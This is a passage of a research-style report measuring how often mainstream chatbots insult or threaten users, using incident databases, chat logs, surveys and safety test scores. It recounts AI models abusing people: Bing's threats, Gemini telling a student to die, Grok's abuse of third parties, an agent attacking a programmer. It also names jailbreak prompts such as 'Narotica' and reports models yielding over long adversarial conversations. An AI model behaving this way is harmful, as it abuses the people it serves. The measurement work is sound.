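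The editors' groupings are more helpful. In the May to July 2026 batch, Atherton put 27 incidents under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, and 11 under chatbots and their risks to users or the people around them. None of those 11 was a hostile reply. Most involved nearly the opposite fault, an assistant that allegedly went along with a user's delusions or helped with violent plans. The previous batch had nine chatbot incidents out of 109, and one of the nine was a hostile reply.

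### A hand count of hostile replies

The alternative to using the totals is to count only the relevant entries. An entry qualifies if its title, its description or an attached report describes a hostile reply from a mainstream assistant, provoked or not. Abuse aimed at people other than the user does not qualify. Each entry counts toward the year in which the event happened.

Atherton's roundups list the titles of all 528 incidents that editors added between June 2025 and July 2026, numbers 1091 to 1618. Only number 1382 qualifies, which covers the insults that Tencent's Yuanbao sent during a coding task. Searches of the older entries for known cases found the Gemini reply and four entries about Bing. The figures for 2023, 2024 and the first months of 2025 are therefore minimums, and those for 2026 include only what editors had added by the end of July.

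| Year of event | Qualifying entries | Separate episodes | Episodes if abuse of other people also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 (Bing: 468, 477, 503, 511) | 1 | 1 |
| 2024 | 1 (Gemini: 845) | 1 | 1 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 (adds Grok: 1198) |
| 2026 | 1 (Yuanbao: 1382) | 1 | 3 (adds MJ Rathbun: 1373, and Grok: 1437) |

Six entries are a tiny part of a database with more than 1,700, and removing the Gemini reply would lower Stanford's total for 2024 only from 233 to 232. The yearly totals would therefore barely change if hostile replies doubled or disappeared.

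The number of hostile exchanges found in the AI Incident Database's four Bing entries depends on whether one counts by title or by content. A search of the titles for threats or insults would have found only *Incident 503*, which is about threats against users and which the database's *Seth Lazar* page dates to 14 February 2023. *Incident 511* covers the argument over film times, which the database describes as an "erratic conversation" that followed a confusion about dates. The title of *Incident 477* is about hallucination, although one of its reports describes Bing berating users. The title of *Incident 468* refers to factual accuracy, but one of the attached headlines calls Bing "an emotionally manipulative liar".

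The editors recorded the Bing affair as four incidents, whereas the variant rule would put any number of similar Gemini replies under one. The four Bing incidents could reasonably have been one, since they involve the same product in the same month. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, a review of more than 750 incidents, found that some patterns of incident are structurally ambiguous and hard to index, and the Bing affair looks like a good example.

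A person could in good faith choose a counting rule that shows a decline, a plateau or an increase. The number of database entries for hostile replies fell from four in 2023 to one in 2024 and has stayed at one or none since, but the number of episodes hardly changed. Episodes appear to be rising if abuse of people other than the user also counts. That rule adds Grok's threats against Will Stancil in 2025 and two episodes in 2026, the agent MJ Rathbun's attack on a programmer and Grok's sexist abuse of the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter.

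It sometimes takes judgement to decide whether an incident counts as a hostile reply from a mainstream chatbot. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 includes a bug that made Gemini repeatedly insult itself, but not the user. The roundup also includes Nomi, which allegedly told an Australian user to stab his father, but that was harmful advice and came from a companion app, not a mainstream chatbot.

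None of the apparent trends is statistically meaningful. If episodes occur independently and at a steady average rate within each year, the 95% interval for a year with one recorded episode runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 episodes a year. For a year with none, it runs from 0 to 3.7. The true average could therefore have risen or fallen severalfold between 2023 and 2026 and still be consistent with these counts.

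The count is somewhat better evidence about large outbreaks than about isolated replies, which can easily escape notice. If another popular assistant had been hostile on Bing's scale, reporters and editors would have found it hard to miss. The closest case in the database is the Grok scandal of July 2025, in which most of the targets were third parties. It is therefore fairly likely that no mainstream assistant has since been as widely hostile to its own users as Bing was in February 2023.

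Even some publicised cases seem to be missing. None of the titles added from February to July 2026 mentions the obscenity that Yuanbao put in a New Year image, although the OECD monitor has an entry for it. The editors may have filed it as a variant of the January case. The threshold of harm may also exclude some insults, because someone whom a chatbot called stupid may have only a screenshot to show, whereas a fraud victim can show a loss. In the roundup for February to April 2026, Atherton acknowledged that the database captures only a fraction of what happens.

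The entries also contain little detail. The Gemini entry has only two reports, far fewer than the number of outlets that covered the story, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how much attention a case received. That entry links to the full conversation, but readers must usually rely on press coverage. The editors have tried to add statements from the companies involved, but *From Incidents to Insights* found very few official responses on record.

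RealHarm, the collection of chatbot failures that includes part of Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing, gives more detail because it reproduces what the user and the chatbot wrote. It is no better for measuring frequency, since its compilers chose from failures that were already public.

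## Logs of real conversations

News stories and database entries cover replies that somebody thought worth reporting. Conversation logs also include ordinary exchanges, so they can be used to calculate how often hostile replies occur. WildChat appears to be the only large public log with monthly toxicity figures. Zhao, Ren and colleagues built it by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through a public web page (*WILDCHAT*, 2024). Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree to let the researchers publish their chats. The page collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and the start of May 2024.

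The researchers ran two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify (a free program) and OpenAI's own moderation tool, over every message. At least one flagged 6.58% of the chatbot's replies and 10.46% of the users' messages.

WildChat starts two months after the Sydney episode, so it has no figure for Bing at its worst, and it covers only OpenAI's models. Visitors reached those models through the researchers' page, which may have lacked instructions and filters that OpenAI used in its ChatGPT app.

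### The fall after June 2023

In April and May 2023, the classifiers flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies than of the users' messages as toxic. This can happen when someone asks for an erotic story in mild words and gets an explicit one back. After June the order reversed. The share of toxic replies dropped sharply and then kept declining.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the change mainly to OpenAI's 27 June update to its models. The log is consistent with this explanation, since it contains an older version of GPT-3.5 labelled 0301 and a newer one labelled 0613, apparently after their dates in March and June. The crossing of the two curves also supports it. If the page had simply attracted milder users that summer, both curves should have fallen together, and there would have been no particular reason for the curve for replies to drop below the one for users' messages.

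The mix of models also changed at almost the same time. The researchers suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 because of its cost, so every conversation in those months used GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had handled perhaps a fifth of the earlier traffic, judging by the number of conversations with each version. Its absence probably can't explain a sharp fall in toxic replies unless GPT-4 had been far more toxic than GPT-3.5. From January 2024, most conversations used GPT-4.

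A few heavy users may also have had a large influence on the curve. Zhao and colleagues counted the most popular jailbreaks, which are trick prompts meant to get a model to ignore its rules. The most common, "Narotica", tells the model to write explicit sexual fiction. Only 211 people used it, but they sent it 3,903 times, and about 62% of the replies were toxic. An update that made the model resist a handful of such prompts would noticeably lower the monthly figure without changing the replies to ordinary requests.

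### What the classifiers had flagged

Sexual content made up 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged. In a sample of English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing, much of it creative. The curve therefore mostly tracks how readily the models wrote erotica on request, so a fall in it reflects a real change in behaviour but not a drop in hostility towards users.

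The classifiers also disagreed about which messages were toxic. At least one flagged 6.58% of replies, but both agreed on only 2.50%. When the researchers read some of the messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier was missing many toxic messages. However, the researchers were checking for toxicity, not for whether a message attacked the person reading it.

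An appendix to the paper breaks the flags down by type. OpenAI's tool flagged 0.70% of messages for harassment and 0.79% for violence, while Detoxify flagged 2.80% for insults and 0.46% for threats. These figures combine messages from users and the chatbot and aren't reported by month, so they can't show whether threatening or insulting replies declined.

The flag rates also don't measure how often the chatbot was hostile. If 0.70% of its replies had really harassed the user, then with about two and a half replies per conversation, roughly one conversation in 56 would have contained an attack. People who used ChatGPT every day in 2023 would have seen one every few weeks. Since that didn't happen, nearly all of the flagged replies must have been fiction, quotation or abuse that the user had requested. Hostile replies are so much rarer than lurid stories that even an accurate classifier's false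 alarms could easily outnumber them.

One of the popular jailbreaks, "4chan user", probably produced some hostile replies. It was named after a web forum known for abusive posts. 56 people sent it a total of 408 times, and about 61% of the replies were toxic. Any that insulted the user count as provoked.

WildChat is therefore weak evidence that hostile replies became rarer. OpenAI's update made its models less likely to produce one broad class of unpleasant text, and the same training could well have made insults less likely too. But the rate of unprovoked insults may also have already been close to zero in April 2023 and stayed there, which would produce the same curve.

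### Why nobody has continued the curve

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of how response times affect users, describes a later WildChat release that runs to July 2025 and includes newer models such as GPT-4o and o1. This release would more than double the length of the series. But its public version contains only conversations that the filters had not flagged as toxic, so a toxicity curve drawn from it would be close to zero by construction. Nobody seems to have published a continuation of the series that uses the withheld conversations.

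The withheld part may be very large. The release is called WildChat-4.8M, but *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists 3.2 million WildChat conversations in a comparison with its own collection. If the page collected 4.8 million in total, the filter removed about a third of them. Such a large share would reflect who was using a free and anonymous page more than how ChatGPT treats people.

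People were certainly using the page differently. The average user message in the larger release is almost seven times as long as in the original, and the average conversation has 1.6 exchanges, down from 2.5. So even with all the data, a rise or fall in hostile replies after May 2024 would be hard to attribute to the models.

### Conversations that users chose to share

ShareChat covers more companies. Most large chatbots let users publish a conversation at a web link, as Vidhay Reddy did after Gemini asked him to die. Yan and colleagues built ShareChat by searching the Internet Archive for such links, and gathered 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude from April 2023 to October 2025. They used the same two classifiers that were used for WildChat.

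Detoxify flagged a toxic reply from the model in 3.0% of the conversations, and OpenAI's tool did so in 5.8%. This difference comes from the choice of classifier and is about as large as the difference between most of the platforms.

Yan and colleagues also report the share of conversations with a flagged message from the user and the share with a flagged message from either side. The last column of the table subtracts the first from the second, which gives the share of conversations in which only the model's messages were flagged as toxic.

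| Platform | Conversations | Toxic reply from the model (Detoxify / OpenAI) | Toxic reply, but no toxic message from the user (Detoxify / OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 3.1% / 6.0% | 0.9% / 2.7% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 0.7% / 2.2% | 0.2% / 1.3% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 5.2% / 8.1% | 1.9% / 3.9% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 2.9% / 6.3% | 0.5% / 2.4% |
| Claude | 946 | 4.8% / 5.2% | 0.9% / 1.6% |
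| All | 142,808 | 3.0% / 5.8% | 0.9% / 2.6% |

The last column is about as close as the published figures from these logs come to measuring unprovoked hostility, but it is still a poor measure. It includes politely worded requests for sex scenes or violent stories. It may also leave out some of the most important cases. Reddy's quiz questions described physical abuse and neglect, so a classifier could have flagged his side of the conversation as well as Gemini's, which would exclude it from this column. The column would be more useful for choosing which conversations to read. There are only a few thousand, so a team could read them all and count the replies that attacked the user.

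Grok has the highest figures on nearly every measure, and Perplexity, which people mainly use as a search engine, has the lowest. Some of this difference presumably reflects what people ask for. The Claude figures are too uncertain to interpret, since 0.9% of 946 conversations is about eight. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies but flagged at least one reply in only 4.8% of its conversations, which suggests that a few long and lurid conversations account for many of the flagged replies.

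Unlike WildChat, ShareChat scores users and models separately for insults and threats, but it gives only averages on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' replies had an average threat score of 0.0006, a third of the users' score, and their average insult score was about a quarter lower than the users'. The models scored higher only on obscenity and, very slightly, on severe toxicity, which fits with sexual content making up much of the remaining toxic text. These averages don't show what percentage of replies were threatening, and one real death threat would barely change them.

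Conversations with more toxic user messages tended to have more toxic replies. For each conversation, Yan and colleagues averaged the toxicity scores of the user's messages and of the chatbot's replies. They then measured the rank correlation between the two averages, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66 on all five platforms with both classifiers. The researchers conclude that more toxic users elicit more toxic replies.

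The correlation doesn't establish this, though it is plausible and agrees with what Microsoft and xAI wrote about their models copying a user's tone. The user's and chatbot's scores also match when a user asks for an obscene joke and gets one, or pastes in a violent news story for a summary. The averages ignore the order of messages, so they can't show whether the user or the chatbot was hostile first. And because about nine in ten conversations had no flagged message, a comparison of rankings depends largely on small differences between harmless conversations. With a measure that gives more weight to extreme scores, the Detoxify correlation for ChatGPT falls from 0.66 to 0.30.

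People also choose which conversations to share. Yan and colleagues expect them to pick ones they consider appropriate or valuable, which would make the collection milder than private use. But the collection could easily overrepresent hostile replies, because few people publish routine answers, while someone insulted by a chatbot has a good reason to publish the link to prove that their screenshot is real.

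Differences in toxicity rates between ShareGPT, WildChat and ShareChat are weak evidence of a trend, because the collections differ so much in who contributed to them and OpenAI may have changed the classifier used to measure toxicity in the meantime. The classifier flagged 5.18% of replies in WildChat and 2.9% of ChatGPT's replies in ShareChat, a drop of more than 40%. But when Zhao and colleagues ran it on ShareGPT, an earlier collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, it flagged only 0.28% of replies, about a tenth of the ShareChat rate.

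ShareChat could support a better test. Nearly all of its ChatGPT messages have timestamps, from May 2023 to August 2025, and many records include the model version. Yan and colleagues used the timestamps to study response times but did not publish monthly toxicity figures. Such figures would still have the sharing bias, but the bias might be similar from month to month.

### How often users are hostile

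Insults from users are the most obvious provocation. The largest audit of them, by Zeng and colleagues, covered 777,453 English conversations from April to August 2023, mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors try and compare models.

They searched the users' messages in two ways, with a list of phrases such as direct insults and attempts to override the model's rules, and with harassment and hate labels from OpenAI's moderation tool. Together these flagged 3.00% of about 1.5 million messages. The researchers then had a language model judge samples of the flagged messages, and one of them checked part of its work. Most of the flags were wrong for this purpose. The corrected estimate comes from three groups:

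- The phrase list alone flagged about 28,500 messages, of which an estimated 39.5% were genuine.
- The moderation labels alone flagged about 13,200, of which 8.1% were aimed at the assistant.
- Both flagged about 3,200, of which 35.0% were aimed at the assistant.

The corrected count is roughly 13,500 messages, or 0.90% of the total, which is 70% lower than the original figure. Swearing caused many of the phrase list's false matches. Only 11.5% of its profanity matches were abuse of the assistant, because people also swear in stories and in text they paste.

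Even 0.90% is too high as an estimate of insults. After the correction, the two largest categories were jailbreak attempts (0.35% of messages) and pressure for sexual content (0.32%), so insults and threats made up only a minority of the total. But both methods also missed some mistreatment. A human reader checked 29 messages that neither had flagged and found four that fit the researchers' broader definition. The sample is tiny, but it shows that 0.90% isn't an upper limit. The researchers also warn that visitors to an arena come to test models, so the rate may not hold for everyday use.

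The audit found that users become ruder as a conversation goes on. The phrase list flagged profanity, insults, threats or hate in 0.84% of first messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. The increase also appeared among conversations that all lasted at least twelve messages, so it isn't just that angry people talk for longer. Some of the hostile replies that models give after fifteen questions may therefore be responses to users who were already hostile, which complicates the idea that long sessions make models hostile.

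Zeng and colleagues applied their correction only to the users' messages. The dataset also includes moderation labels for the assistants' replies, so somebody could apply the same correction to those by reading a sample of the flagged replies and counting how many were aimed at the user. That would give an estimate for 2023, and it seems to be the most useful study not yet published.

A more recent figure, which made headlines in November 2026, is that about a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot (Cawley, 2026, *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*). It comes from the company Searchable, which, rather than polling users, analysed millions of anonymous messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other chatbots between September 2025 and September 2026 (葉, 2026, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*).

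In that data, 52% of the hostile messages followed a failure such as a wrong answer, an ignored instruction or a misunderstanding. Another 8% came after the chatbot refused a request or lectured the user. Most of this hostility was therefore a reaction to bad service, like that of the person who asked Bing about Avatar. The insults didn't seem to help, as chatbots solved the problem in 24% of cases where the user was abusive and 35% where the user wasn't, although people with harder problems are also more likely to get angry.

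The figures of a third of users and 0.90% of messages are compatible. If every message had a 0.90% chance of being abusive, a person who sent about 45 messages, as many people do in a week, would have a one-in-three chance of having sent at least one abusive message. The calculation assumes that all users and messages are alike, which they aren't, but it shows why a share of users can't be used as a share of messages.

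Survey results vary even more. Nearly 70% of users admitted to swearing at chatbots out of frustration in a survey covered by TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*. In a Talker Research survey of 2,000 people, only 7% described their manner towards AI as sometimes impolite. Both could be true, because the first figure includes anyone who has ever sworn at a chatbot, while the second is based on people's usual style.

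These studies show that mainstream assistants receive insults all the time. They don't show whether users have become more abusive, because none of them repeats the same measurement in different years. If the assistants commonly insulted users back, millions of people would have seen it. It is easier to test how a particular model responds with experiments that send the same insults to several assistants.

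A new Anthropic rule forbidding sustained and needless abuse of Claude took effect on 12 November 2026, as 葉 also reported. If Anthropic enforces it, hostile replies that users provoke from Claude could become rarer without any change in the model.

### Companion apps respond differently

Companion apps show what can happen when a chatbot goes along with abuse. For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations that users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. In 27% of them, a moderation tool gave at least one message a high score for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm.

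The researchers then had GPT-4.1 sort the chatbots' responses to the worst user messages. The bots played along with about 45% of the harassment and with 60% to 70% of the sexual and violent messages, and they politely refused less than 10% of the time. When a user swore at one bot, it answered in character by screaming with rage. These figures are rough because GPT-4.1's labels matched human readers' labels only 61% of the time. Playing along is a separate category from retaliation, so the 45% isn't a rate of hostile replies.

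Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their counts for harassment are much closer. In the first message that each side sent in a screenshot, users passed the harassment threshold 827 times and chatbots 679 times. In each of the next three turns, more chatbots than users passed it for the first time. The first message in a screenshot is also rarely the first in the conversation, so a chatbot or user that seems to attack without warning may be responding to an earlier message that isn't shown.

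Reddit's audience probably made the collection more extreme. Commenters often treated the most disturbing replies as jokes, which gives people a reason to provoke a bot and post the result. But this selection probably explains only part of the difference from mainstream assistants. Companion apps are also built for role play, and their users want bots that can play characters such as an angry lover well.

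Extreme language from companion bots increased during 2023, in step with that of their users, while toxic replies in WildChat became less common. A study that mixed the two kinds of product could have found either trend, depending on how many conversations it took from each.

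## Safety test scores and refusal rates

Conversation logs reflect changes in the people who use the models as well as changes in the models themselves. Safety tests can avoid this problem because a developer can give every new model the same prompts. Developers run such tests before a release and publish the results in a system card, a document about the model's safety. Scores from one fixed test run from 2023 to 2026 would be a good record of how readily models produce abuse, but no developer appears to have published such a series.

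### How a harassment test works

OpenAI described the basic method in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and it has changed little since:

1. The developer decides what its policies forbid, such as threats or harassment.
2. It collects prompts that are likely to elicit forbidden text. A simple one might ask for a message to frighten a former colleague.
3. The model answers each prompt.
4. A grader reads each answer and decides whether it breaks the policy. In 2023 OpenAI used classifiers and human reviewers, but its grader is now another language model.
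5. The score is the percentage of answers that the grader accepts.

A score of 80% means that the grader objected to one answer in five. The developer picks prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so the score doesn't show how often ordinary replies are abusive.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's recent models did almost perfectly on an older "standard" set of prompts, so it introduced a harder set called Production Benchmarks, based on difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says these conversations are typically very long and include bad replies by earlier models. The new model writes the next reply, so it has to avoid following their example. Some of the bad replies may be insults to the user, which would make the test more relevant to hostile replies, but OpenAI has not published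 the conversations. Willison complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the benchmark tests beyond the names of its categories.

A model can pass a safety test without refusing anything. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions, in which the model helps as far as the policy allows instead of choosing between full help and a flat refusal. A refusal rate measures only how often a model declines requests, so it can't be compared directly with these newer safety test scores.

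### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The earliest figures date from March 2023, a month after the Sydney episode. OpenAI gave its models the openings of sentences from the web and measured how often they continued with toxic text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives rates of 6.48% for GPT-3.5 and 0.73% for GPT-4. Many of the openings were harmless, so this old test picked up toxic text that nobody had requested, although the text could be about anyone. Microsoft confirmed the same month that Bing's chatbot had been running on an early version of GPT-4. The version OpenAI tested had presumably received more safety training, but a low toxicity score clearly did not guarantee that a product built on the model would treat its users well.

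OpenAI's series of harassment scores on the harder set seems to be the longest that is public. OpenAI introduced that set in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. The table below starts a month later with OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which compares two models that anyone can download with older ones such as GPT-4o. The same model often gets a different score in a later card. The August version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, scored 65.3% in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and 68.3% in the GPT-5.1 addendum two weeks later. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, went from 74.9% in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) to 70.6% in *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI then merged harassment into its "hate" category in *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) because the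 two overlapped. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 82.7% in that category in May. In August, it scored 100% in *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's account of updates to ChatGPT's models.

| Source and date | Category | Acceptable answers | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Harassment/threatening | GPT-4o 74.5%; o4-mini 69.5%; gpt-oss-120b 83.2%; gpt-oss-20b 81.9% | Harder set, a month old, reported alongside the standard one |
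| OpenAI, October 2025 | Harassment/threatening | GPT-5 Instant: August version 65.3%, October version 70.6% | No change announced |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Harassment | GPT-5 Instant: August version 68.3%, October version 74.5%; GPT-5.1 Instant 83.6%; GPT-5 Thinking 81.5%; GPT-5.1 Thinking 74.7% | New category name; repeated models score 3 to 4 points higher |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Harassment | GPT-5.1 Instant 83.6%; GPT-5.2 Instant 77.0%; GPT-5.1 Thinking 74.9%; GPT-5.2 Thinking 85.9% | Almost none |
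| OpenAI, March 2026 | Harassment | GPT-5.1 Thinking 70.6%; GPT-5.2 Thinking 81.0%; GPT-5.4 Thinking 79.0% | Repeated models score 4 to 5 points lower |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Hate, including harassment | GPT-5.1 Instant 92.3%; GPT-5.2 Instant 85.2%; GPT-5.3 Instant 90.4%; GPT-5.5 Instant 82.7% | Two categories merged |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Hate | GPT-5.3 Instant 100%; GPT-5.5 Instant 100%, June update 96.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol 98.2%; GPT-5.6 Luna 96.5% | Repeated models score 10 to 17 points higher |

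Even two cards from the same week can use different categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published two days before the GPT-5.4 card, has no harassment category, and its hate category covers only abuse of protected groups. In September 2026, OpenAI renamed the metric to "safe completion rate". Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on all of these safety evaluations.

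OpenAI warns in its later cards that policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol together for the August card, Sol scored slightly lower. Yet Sol's August score was more than 15 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant's score in the May card.

Scores within one card can be compared fairly, and adding up the differences gives a rough trend. Among the Thinking models, GPT-5.1 scored 6.8 points below GPT-5, GPT-5.2 scored 11.0 points above GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 scored 2.0 points below GPT-5.2. The net gain over the four models is about two points, which is too small to mean much. The Instant models improved more, from 68.3% to 77.0% between August and December 2025, but GPT-5.1 Instant scored 83.6% in between.

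Some of this movement is probably noise. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 7.7 points below GPT-5.3 Instant on hate, but OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that the test was small. The August scores for hate are all consistent with a set of 57 conversations, of which Sol failed one and Luna two, though larger sets are also possible. In a set of 57, one bad answer would change the score by almost two points.

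The series also starts too late. Its oldest model is a later version of GPT-4o, which first came out in 2024. None of these cards includes results on the harder test for the GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 of early 2023, so the 2026 scores can't be linked to the period of the Sydney transcripts. Other developers' figures can't fill the gap. A harassment score from Google or xAI would not be on the same scale, because each company writes its own policies and chooses its own prompts and grader.

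### Tests with trick prompts

Jailbreak tests are more relevant to provoked replies, because trick prompts can make a polite model produce hostile messages. To test GPT-5, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests and reported a combined score for abuse, disinformation and hate. GPT-4o gave acceptable answers 98.1% of the time, the faster GPT-5 model 97.8%, and GPT-5 Thinking 99.9%. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update raised the faster model's score from 96.7% to 98.1%. These scores were already so close to 100% that further progress could barely show.

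This series soon ended too. From November 2025, OpenAI published one overall jailbreak score with no separate figure for abuse. In December it removed the examples that all its models had consistently handled safely, and in March 2026 it switched to simulated attackers that adapt over several messages.

The newest jailbreak tests focus on more dangerous failures than hostile replies. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of attacks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and its test with adaptive attackers scores whether an answer could meaningfully help someone do harm. An insult would probably pass because it wouldn't give that kind of help. These priorities make sense for a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws, but the tests provide little evidence about whether users can still goad a chatbot into abusing them.

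### Abuse on request and abuse nobody requested

The main weakness of a harassment test is its choice of prompts. A competent grader would very probably reject Gemini's message telling a student to die, and might well reject Bing's attack on the person who asked about Avatar. But these users had asked for an answer to a quiz question and for film times, and nobody would think of putting such requests in a test of whether a model writes abuse when asked.

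Training that makes a model less likely to write threats at a user's request probably also makes it less likely to threaten the user, because the same model writes both. It would be surprising if a company had greatly reduced one kind of threat and increased the other.

A model's safety test score may not reflect how it treats its users. A model may lose points for writing a convincing bully for a school play, even though it insulted no one, and one that refuses too much may score well but annoy its users. Searchable found that refusals and lectures provoke some of the abuse that users send. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. If so, its lower refusal rate could reduce the number of quarrels.

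In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while the share GPT-3.5 answered rose from 2% to 8%. Yet toxic replies in the WildChat logs, which soon came only from GPT-3.5, fell after the June update. GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have refused fewer sensitive questions while producing less toxic text in actual use.

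Many refusal rates also describe only a model's first reply. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three downloadable models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for specialised medical advice or dangerous information about weapons. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% by the sixth and 15–44% by the 51st.

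The replies kept getting worse even when the simulated user's messages became milder. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the earlier requests and concessions, which remain in the conversation, influence what the model writes next. This fits Microsoft's explanation that Bing went wrong in long sessions. But the experiment used only two requests and one classifier, with no human check. It also measured whether models gave in to a user, which a model can do while remaining polite.

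### Estimates for ordinary conversations

In March 2026 OpenAI tried a method that avoids the problem with the difficult prompts. It took ChatGPT conversations broadly representative of recent use, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new version of the last reply in each. Software then labelled the new replies. OpenAI estimated that about 47 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking would violate its harassment policy, compared with 56 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 had instead scored lower than GPT-5.2, though both differences were small.

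By June the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI had changed its method substantially between the two estimates, so the drop from 47 to 8.6 isn't evidence of improvement. When it ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the same simulation, it found no significant difference in harassment.

These are the closest published figures to a rate of hostile replies from a mainstream assistant. The prompts come from real use, so the figures would include an insult to someone asking about film times, but also a cruel joke about a colleague that the user had requested. OpenAI doesn't report the two separately. The rate of hostile replies is therefore probably well below 8.6 per 100,000, although the policy may not cover every mild insult. Even a small fraction of that rate could affect many people, since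 8.6 per 100,000 is 86,000 per billion replies.

OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may not be accurate enough for such rare events. As in WildChat, false alarms could outnumber real cases. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would produce ten false alarms per 100,000 replies, more than the whole estimate.

The method is also weak at detecting hostility that builds over a conversation, because it replaces only the last reply and an older model wrote all the earlier ones. A new model that became hostile step by step, as Bing sometimes did, would look better in this simulation than in real use, because the older model's polite replies would keep steering it back to politeness. The simulation also leaves out conversations with images and conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

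The estimates don't include the filters and other safeguards around the model, so the rate users experience should be lower. But the instructions and filters added to a model can also raise the rate. Grok's outburst of July 2025 came after xAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions, and a test of the bare model before release would have missed it.

OpenAI already measures some other faults that users don't request. It reported that in early trials with real users, excessive flattery was less common with GPT-5's faster model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In large samples of real traffic, it found deceptive replies 1.6% of the time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The company could count insults similarly, by having a grader check whether each reply attacks the user, but it would need larger samples because hostile replies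 are much rarer. OpenAI noted that its trials with real users were too small to measure even the rare bad replies to people in distress with much precision.

### Automated behaviour audits

Anthropic's system cards also include an automated behavioural audit. One model plays the user and sets up a situation, the model under test responds over several exchanges, and another model scores the transcript for misconduct. The simulated user doesn't have to ask for anything forbidden, so the audit could detect unrequested hostility.

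The results vary by model. In July 2026 Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In September it described Mythos 5.1, in that model's card, as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on LessWrong, puts Mythos 5.1 ahead of Mythos 5 and slightly below Opus 5. It attributes the relative weakness to accepting claims of authorisation that the model couldn't verify and to cooperating with misuse, neither of which has much to do with insulting people.

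An audit's overall score is hard to use as evidence about hostile replies, because a score that combines many faults can improve while one of them gets worse, and rudeness is probably a minor component. Anthropic divided the audit results in a June 2026 card into several groups, including harmful behaviour and cooperation with misuse, inappropriate uncooperative behaviour, and misleading users. An unprovoked insult might count as harmful or uncooperative. A separate score for hostility towards a cooperative user, published for every new model, would be much more useful.

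OpenAI has built part of what such a test would need. In its dynamic benchmarks, a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, and the grader checks every reply, not just the last. The conversations cover mental health, self-harm and unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable replies in the mental health conversations rose from 75.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 98.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A reply like Gemini's would presumably fail the self-harm test if it came up there. But these conversations simulate people with serious problems, whereas Bing's quarrels began with ordinary complaints and corrections. OpenAI could adapt the method by simulating a user who points out the model's mistakes and grows impatient.

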